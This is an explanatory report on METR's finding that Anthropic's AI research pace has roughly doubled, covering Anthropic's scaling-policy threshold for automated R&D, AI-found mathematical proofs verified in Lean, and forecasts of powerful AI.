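METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

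The data included models that Anthropic had not released. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. They finished training between July and October. METR saw their scores but did not have unrestricted access to the models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions and to say when they depended on something it could not show.

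Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. That reason is plausible, but the redactions still mean that readers can check some of METR's conclusions much better than others.

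METR disclosed two more facts that affect how much to trust its assessment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

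METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. METR compared how steeply scores on it rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

The result was a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The size of a point cancels out in the ratio. With made-up numbers, if Anthropic's best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the company makes almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

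One model's score can change a ratio like this a lot when the later period is only a year long and contains few models. If the newest model in the example had scored three points lower, the gain would be 16 points and the speed-up 1.6. METR therefore repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost all of them were around two.

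Press reports have used several of METR's figures as if they were the same uncertainty range. They answer different questions.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | The change in the AECI's slope, with its statistical error |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The spread of results when METR changed how it did the analysis |
| 1.4 | The result when METR included models from all developers |
| About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it could not publish |

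Mowshowitz calls 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but METR says only that it "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to either number, so neither is a limit. The comparison period also varies. METR's overall judgement uses a baseline that starts in March 2024, but Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a sentence from the same report that compares the past year's benchmark progress with the two years from October 2023.

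If including other developers makes the earlier line steeper, the same recent progress looks less unusual. In the invented example, an earlier rise of about 14 points a year instead of 10 would bring the ratio down to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's early figures may understate its progress at the time, in which case some of the recent growth is catching up and 1.9 is too high. Or its models may have been less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case comparing Anthropic with its own past is the better test. The published evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

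Ord, the philosopher who criticised the scaling curves, also arrives at 1.4, but by a different argument. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If 5 of the 19 points in the example came from such a jump, the underlying rate would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is fair to METR, but it cannot persuade readers who want to see the redacted evidence for themselves.

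The result also depends on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. A system card, the document a lab publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, had given a speed-up of 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its figure is higher because it added data from models still inside the company.

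Still, some skeptics of the result have changed their minds. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of it against public data, hoping to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced. Greenblatt, who had caught Anthropic overstating its share of AI-written code, had expected research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and now says he was seriously wrong. A factor of at least 1.4 seems likely. The case for a factor of two is good but depends partly on trusting METR.

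### How much of the speed-up AI caused

The index alone does not show why it began rising faster. More computing power is the obvious candidate, since Anthropic keeps adding it, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, it can keep the index rising at its old pace, but something else is needed to make the index rise faster. Ord's objection still stands, because compute can grow at a steady average rate even if it is added in large, uneven steps.

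Staff growth could also explain the steeper slope. Anthropic has more than five times as many employees as at the end of 2024, although the total includes people who do no research. A change of method is another possible explanation. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry had sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. The slope can therefore double without AI doing much of the research.

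METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the trend first steepened. Anthropic's August risk report, one of its regular assessments of the dangers its models pose, likewise attributed the 2025 speed-up to other factors, but called AI a key reason the faster trend had continued. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

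METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. AI would therefore be making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2).

Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is missing from the public version. The remaining evidence is suggestive. The line steepened around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own, and Anthropic's researchers say that AI has sped up their own areas a great deal. One described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." A tool could plausibly speed up research this way even without producing good ideas itself. If testing an idea takes an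 afternoon of a researcher's attention instead of a week, the team can test more ideas, including bad ones.

AI cannot yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. People at Anthropic told METR that most of the speedup comes from AI assisting researchers, though they also described "signs of life" in fully autonomous work.

In September, Anthropic used an automation index to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from almost none earlier in the year. On more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, it did at least large chunks under close direction.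 Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

These shares are high enough to make a doubling possible. Suppose they are shares of researchers' time, Claude makes the 26% of work it leads ten times faster, and 10% of work gets no help. Research would then go twice as fast overall if the remaining 64% went only about 1.7 times faster (0.26/10 + 0.64/1.7 + 0.10 ≈ 0.5). But Anthropic's index doesn't measure time saved, and better assistants don't by themselves make training runs finish sooner.

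### Why staff report a twelvefold gain

In October, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

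METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also noted that METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

It is also unclear what "12 times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a useful test in April, when the claimed gain was fourfold. Would Anthropic be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead work four hours for every hour that passed, without getting tired? The extra time would speed up everything they do, including meetings and thinking. The post called a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. For the October figure to pass the same test, Anthropic would have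 to need at least twelve hours for every one to make up for losing AI. Few employees are likely to have had this in mind when they answered a poll.

A large gain in labour and a much smaller gain in progress can both be real, however. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and economists often represent this by giving labour an exponent below one:

speed-up in progress = (speed-up in labour)^α

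With α = 0.5, a fourfold gain in labour doubles the pace of progress, and a twelvefold gain raises it about 3.5 times. A twelvefold gain would only double the pace if α were about 0.28, which would mean that extra labour adds little without more chips. Nobody has published a reliable value of α for a frontier lab. It is more likely that the poll figure is too high, though some of the difference probably comes from researchers waiting for experiments.

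### Benchmarks and messier work

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because the AECI consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Naam argues that automatically graded tests favor clear-cut problems and so exaggerate how well AI handles real work. He supported this with OpenAI's internal data but could not do the same for Anthropic, which has released nothing as detailed about how often its agents succeed at everyday research.

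Rodriguez replies that benchmarks can also miss progress. METR found that AI's math scores were not rising much faster than before, even though models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident in its August assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered every improvement.

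These replies show that the index can be too high or too low, but they don't answer Naam's objection. A model might improve twice as fast at well-defined problems and no faster at choosing which experiment to run. People still lead that part of research, and a self-improving system would have to take it over. Until Anthropic publishes success rates for its own research tasks, the doubling shows only what its models can do in tests.

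METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low, which would make normal progress afterwards look like acceleration. The comparison with all developers largely removes this problem, since it doesn't depend on Anthropic's early record, and it still gives 1.4. METR also lists reasons to think the opposite, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

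### Whether Anthropic crossed its own line

Whether the figure is above or below two matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models become more dangerous. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the policy's threshold for automated research. Either one model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year. The second also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that a continuing trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

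In August, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2". METR used figures from a private version of the risk report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's statement was therefore true, but it gave little indication of how close the speed-up was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, lean towards thinking that they had not.

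The company's position then changed quickly. The table combines dates and figures from Zinner, Mowshowitz and Infobae.

| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic said it | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | A speed-up of less than 2 |
| Late September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| By early November | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
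| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met it, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements don't contradict each other, because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. Anthropic has a good reason to act on expectations, because benchmark scores reflect how fast research was going some months earlier, when researchers were building the tested models. In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

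Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's central guesses are less conclusive, because the result depends on the comparison. Anthropic's pace is about twice its old rate, but only about 1.7 times what it would be today without AI, if the 80% is right. According to Zinner, the policy calls for comparing Anthropic's progress with both the fastest it has sustained without significant help from AI and what it would expect now without that help. That may be part of why the company relied on forecasts rather than results.

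Nobody outside Anthropic can check those forecasts, because the filing doesn't specify the future models or the size and timing of the expected speed-up, and the company removed its forecasts from METR's public report. On 5 November, McCandlish said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy. That analysis would need to include the three missing details for outsiders to check the determination.

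### Whether the loop can keep itself going

In recursive self-improvement, better models keep making research faster, so the line on the chart should curve upwards. A doubling of pace alone doesn't amount to that, because a good new tool can speed up research just once, which makes the line steeper but leaves it straight.

Rodriguez describes one possible version of that curve, in which Anthropic makes two years of progress in one year, the next two years' worth in six months, the next in three months, and the next in six weeks. However many steps there are, they add up to less than two years (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months), so something would have to slow the process down. The sequence also depends on each step doubling the speed of research and being no harder than the last.

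Later steps usually are harder, because researchers use up the easier ideas first. Let s be the factor by which one step speeds up research, and h the factor by which the next step is harder:

time for the next step = time for the last step × h / s

If each step doubles the speed of research and the next step takes 1.5 times as much work, a step that took 12 months is followed by steps of 9 and then about 7 months, so progress accelerates. If each step makes research 1.5 times as fast and the next takes twice as much work, the next steps take 16 and then about 21 months. AI would still be speeding up research in the second case, but progress would slow unless the company also added more people and chips.

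METR's data can't show which case Anthropic is in. They cover one year and a handful of models, which is too little to tell a steep straight line from the start of a curve, especially if Mythos contributed a jump. Before the project, METR's team thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on adding compute. The result is therefore some evidence that h is smaller than they had assumed.

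METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute, and data. It saw no evidence that any of these would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it could not rule out much faster progress within six months. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

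## Scientific discoveries promised for 2026

Outsiders can check published discoveries themselves, but they must trust the AI labs for most evidence about their internal research. Altman and OpenAI both forecast that AI would begin to make discoveries in 2026. In mathematics, AI far exceeded both forecasts. There is much less evidence from laboratory science, and the best-known case is disputed.

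### Two modest forecasts

Altman forecast novel insights for 2026 but didn't name a field or say how important they would be. OpenAI forecast very small discoveries in 2026. It was also "pretty confident" of "more significant" discoveries in 2028 and beyond, though it said it could be wrong.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI executives had to delete posts that wrongly claimed GPT-5 had solved open mathematics problems. By January 2026, Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, was describing the model as a sparring partner, though he still expected AI to do for science in 2026 what it had done for software engineering in 2025. The mathematician Terence Tao estimated at the time that AI could solve 1% to 2% of open problems with minimal human help.

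Epoch AI found a similar figure in a September test. It assembled 68 unsolved problems from the hundreds left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Erdős's problems vary widely in difficulty. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two of the 68, or about 3%. That rate is low, but both solutions were new discoveries, which is arguably enough to meet OpenAI's forecast.

### What a proof checked in Lean guarantees

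Most of the year's larger claims came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The check is the same whether a person or an unreliable AI model wrote the proof.

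If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the theorem exactly as the file states it. An author can leave a gap by marking a step "sorry" or adding an extra axiom, but reviewers can find both quickly. A wrong definition is harder to spot. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. If a file defined that function as 1 everywhere, the function would have no zeros, the claim would be trivially true, and Lean would accept the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls the result of such an error a theorem that is true but "off target".

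In *MENTA v6*, posted on the Lean community's forum in May 2025, González (2025) announced that he had formalized an equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis without any "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof. Five minutes later, another member pointed to a line labelled as a stub (a placeholder) for the function itself.

Until recently, few mathematicians wrote formal proofs because the work was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). That changed in 2026. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) reports a post in which Tao said AI was finishing almost every formalization task in his number theory project within hours. A few weeks earlier, skilled volunteers had needed weeks to claim and finish such a task.

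### The Navier–Stokes equations

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By summer 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a second, with a written proof and a Lean version.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For constant density, with suitable units, they are:

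∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The prize question is whether motion that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Clay's official text gives four versions of the problem. A and B require a proof that this never happens, while C and D require an example in which it does. OpenAI's system proved C and D with a fluid that starts at rest and develops a singularity under a smooth outside force, while its energy stays finite.

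It is easy to invent a flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. Usually that force blows up too, which makes the example worthless. OpenAI's agents found a vortex that shrinks and keeps speeding up, in which the huge terms cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

People had already done much of the groundwork. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, built singular flows by combining an infinite series of smooth "layers". By 2023 they had a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but combining the layers made the force too rough. The remaining problem was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the prize problem,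 called the two men the heroes of the story.

On 1 September, OpenAI gave all the open Millennium problems to groups of agents running on an unreleased model. Some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, the researchers moved most of their effort to Navier–Stokes. They also used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, so Epoch's fixed-budget run may greatly understate what AI can do with an Erdős problem.

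The result settles the problem as Clay posed it, but it doesn't show that a fluid with no outside force can break down, so it is slightly narrower than the headlines suggested. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats this as a reason for doubt. That seems a weak reason, since anyone can check the proof by running it in Lean.

It is harder to settle who deserves credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Claude and Codex. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about the pair. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the Codex sessions that contained their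 drafts, and he says he got no answer (Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*).

OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It "cannot rule out" that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. It also notes that the proofs differ and that its Euler result needs no outside force. Lean can confirm that both teams' proofs are correct, but it cannot show where the ideas came from.

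The two teams used Lean differently. Buckmaster and Alpöge published three results with finished Lean proofs but held back a fourth, on an easier variant of Navier–Stokes, because its check was incomplete, according to Computational Complexity (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof, only some of which had Lean proofs. The manuscripts include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Referees are unlikely to have checked hundreds of papers by early December, so most of those results are still unconfirmed.

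### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers for which the sum itself has no value. It equals zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. If so, prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. The number of primes up to x, written π(x), would then stay close to a standard estimate, li(x), for every x above 2,657:

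|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate could be off by at most 1.1 million.

On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note and a 17.4-million-line Lean proof, which he said he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which many other theorems assume. Anthropic had made its stock market debut the day before, as Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* points out. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical explanation.

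Alpöge began serious work on 6 October and reached the breakthrough on 15 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

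Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the core argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarizes his explanation. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties conflict, much as no whole number strictly between zero and a million is divisible by a million.

Alpöge says he chose the approach and Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admits in a footnote that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

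The proof quickly passed its formal checks. On 21 November, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the statement and the proof. They used several independent checkers and ran them on a copy that could not execute any malicious code hidden in the original files, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

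A wrong definition is also very unlikely. Sutherland confirmed that the proof targets the version of the hypothesis in the Mathlib library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, had described that formal statement 16 months earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded the theorem to make it easier to prove.

Alpöge had said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but he later called this a joke. The code was far longer than necessary, though volunteers who tried to delete unused parts could remove only about 8%, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, 99.6% shorter, all of it written by Claude. They had expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries and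 repackaged it. Some parts needed new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer.

Mathematicians still have to understand the proof. When Sernau released the short version, nobody had read it through and no paper accompanied it. Rubinstein's fuller account had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still left several steps unexplained, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). AI helped write two other expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and no independent person has fully reviewed either. As of 1 December, nobody had shown a serious error in the proof.

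The Clay Mathematics Institute takes much longer to accept a proof than Lean takes to check one. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. It could not award the prize before late 2028.

A formal check can save experts a lot of time. Alessandro Masullo has spent twelve years working without AI on a rival proof, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. He has a 940-page manuscript but no Lean version, and Mowshowitz writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. Experts will have to follow Masullo's argument before they can judge it, whereas they could confirm Alpöge's proof in a day without understanding it.

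### A disputed enzyme

The one prominent claim in laboratory science came on 23 September, when Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

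Both accounts could be true, because "helped discover" is a weak claim. An outsider would need to see what the group told Claude and what Claude added to judge how much it contributed. If the group supplied the main finding, Claude was closer to an analyst than a discoverer. The case is too unclear to count as a discovery by AI, though even a modest original contribution would fulfill a forecast of "very small" discoveries.

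### Whether OpenAI promised too little

By early December the evidence behind the main claims varied widely.

| Result | Announced in 2026 by | Formal check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity in the Euler equations, with an outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 7 September | Complete | A more readable proof |
| Singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force | OpenAI, 8 September | Complete | Formal acceptance by Clay |
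| Novel enzyme system | Anthropic, 23 September | Not possible | Agreement on who found what |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, 6 October | Many, but not all | Review of the rest |
| Riemann hypothesis and its generalized form | Alpöge, 20 November | Complete, with several independent checkers | A full explanation that people have reviewed |
| Extension of the Riemann proof to further zeta functions | Axiom Math, 29 November | Passes, but assumes three outside theorems | Confirmation that they match the published theorems |

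Both discovery promises were met before their 31 December deadline. OpenAI's requires only very small discoveries. Altman's is slightly harder to grade, because brute search could in principle produce a correct proof without any insight. But Rubinstein extracted a central idea from the Riemann proof, and an idea that nobody had used this way before is a fair example of a novel insight.

In mathematics, OpenAI promised much less than it delivered. It was confident of "more significant" discoveries from 2028, but they arrived in September 2026. OpenAI seems to have been surprised, rather than to have deliberately set a target it couldn't miss. "We didn't expect it to solve any," its researcher Noam Brown said of the six open Millennium problems, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Outsiders' predictions were no better.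 A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, Mowshowitz notes.

OpenAI's forecast was about science in general, however, and outside mathematics "very small" may have been about right. Amodei's powerful AI would have to reach Nobel level in most fields, including biology, so a mathematical proof alone can't show that it has arrived.

### Why mathematics moved first

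Trying a great many ideas is worthwhile when each can be checked quickly and reliably. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem has a one in 1,000 chance of success. With 10,000 attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995), and an automatic checker can pick it out. A laboratory that can test only 50 ideas a year would have about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). OpenAI's agents shared ideas, so their attempts weren't independent, but they could still try far more ideas than such a laboratory. Developers can also use the same check in training, by rewarding a model whenever its proof passes.

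Yudkowsky expects these methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. That is plausible for research whose results can be clearly scored, but less plausible for research that needs the kind of judgement the agents lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' test.

The 2026 successes don't test Hassabis's doubt that AI can come up with a good question, because people had chosen and precisely stated both famous problems long before any model worked on them.

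## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027

When Amodei defined powerful AI in October 2024, the abilities he listed included proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and working alone for weeks. Models can now do the first of these. Anthropic adopted the early-2027 date as a company, which is unusual. Greenblatt, who examined the forecast for Redwood Research in November 2025, knew of no other AI company with an official timeline.

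Most of Amodei's essay is about what could happen to medicine, poverty and government in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, so its timeline depends on the arrival date.

### How the wording changed

| When | Where | Wording | Period it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's essay | "Could come as early as 2026" | 2026 or later |
| 6 March 2025 | Submission to the White House science office | "Could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 or later |
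| March 2025 | Anthropic's post about the submission | "We expect" | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| January 2026 | Amodei's essay | "As little as 1–2 years away" | January 2027 or later |
| February 2026 | Amodei's interview with Patel | A hunch, at about even odds, of one to two years, perhaps three | February 2027 to February 2029 |
| June 2026 | Amodei's policy essay | "Likely" after "a year or two" more of scaling | June 2027 to June 2028 |

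In the submission, Anthropic wrote only that such systems "could emerge" by late 2026 or 2027. In the post, it changed "could emerge" to "we expect" and "2027" to "early 2027". The submission does contain one unqualified prediction, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt takes that to mean a probability of perhaps 80%. A company that was 80% sure of powerful AI by January 2029 might have thought there was an even chance of it by early 2027, or only that it was possible.

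Anthropic's leaders made similar forecasts outside the post. Lockwood, whose website collects predictions about AGI, notes that Amodei repeated the 2026–2027 range in January 2025. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like this view. But Greenblatt knew of nobody else at Anthropic who expected powerful AI so soon.

If Anthropic believed the post, its forecast date has slipped by nearly a year. Even on a generous reading, "early 2027" ends in June 2027, when the period in Amodei's June 2026 essay begins. If the submission was closer to what the company believed, the slip is about six months. In January 2026, Amodei also asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel winner, appearing "in ~2027". That was a thought experiment, but it suggests he had 2027 in mind rather than 2026.

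Clark's view is clearer because he gave numbers. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 455*, that he now reluctantly believed AI research would "be end-to-end automated". The Decoder reported his odds that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement as about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. A country of geniuses in a data center ought to be able to build its own successor, so Clark seems to have put the odds of powerful AI by early 2027 well below even. That is hard to reconcile with the words "we expect" in Anthropic's forecast.

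Anthropic also set its firm date for an easier definition of powerful AI. Amodei's 2024 essay requires a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields, including writing. The 2025 documents require only abilities "matching or exceeding" a Nobel winner's and leave out writing, so a system that wrote poor novels could still qualify. They also drop the requirement that the system use a computer better than the most capable humans, and their lists of properties don't mention speed or millions of copies. In January 2026 Amodei repeated the 2024 definition in full.

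### Greenblatt's test

None of these versions specifies what would count as failure. Greenblatt therefore worked out what a system that fitted Amodei's description should be able to do:

- It could advance AI research without human help, at least as fast as people do now.
- In most scientific fields, it could take over virtually all the research that people at any one company can do remotely.
- It could do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in America.

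If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he counts the forecast as false. The test is about ability, so it doesn't matter whether employers have handed over the work. The result would be unclear if a system could automate AI research but was still a poor biologist. Outsiders might also need time to judge the forecast if a lab didn't release its best model.

Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast a 6% chance of coming true. One reader of the Redwood Research essay checked this with a rule of thumb for how often long-running trends break. METR's trend in task length had held for six years, so the rule gave roughly a 22% chance of a break over the next two years. If half of all breaks go upwards, the chance of a dramatic acceleration is about 11%, and only some accelerations would be large enough to produce powerful AI.

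He assumed a 50% chance of a hit under Anthropic's view, because the company gave no number. On that assumption, a miss would be weaker evidence against Anthropic's view than it sounds. Someone who began by giving the two views equal odds should still give Anthropic's about a one-third chance of being the better one after a miss (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.94) ≈ 0.35), and about a 90% chance after a hit.

### A path to March 2027

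Anthropic gave no 2026 milestones that outsiders could use to check whether its forecast was on track, so Greenblatt proposed some. He started with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that forecasters published in 2025. In the scenario, it takes until September 2027 for AI to reach roughly the level Amodei predicted. Greenblatt judged that actual progress in October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that point. Reaching powerful AI by March 2027 would mean fitting those 27 months of progress into 17, or about 60% of the time.

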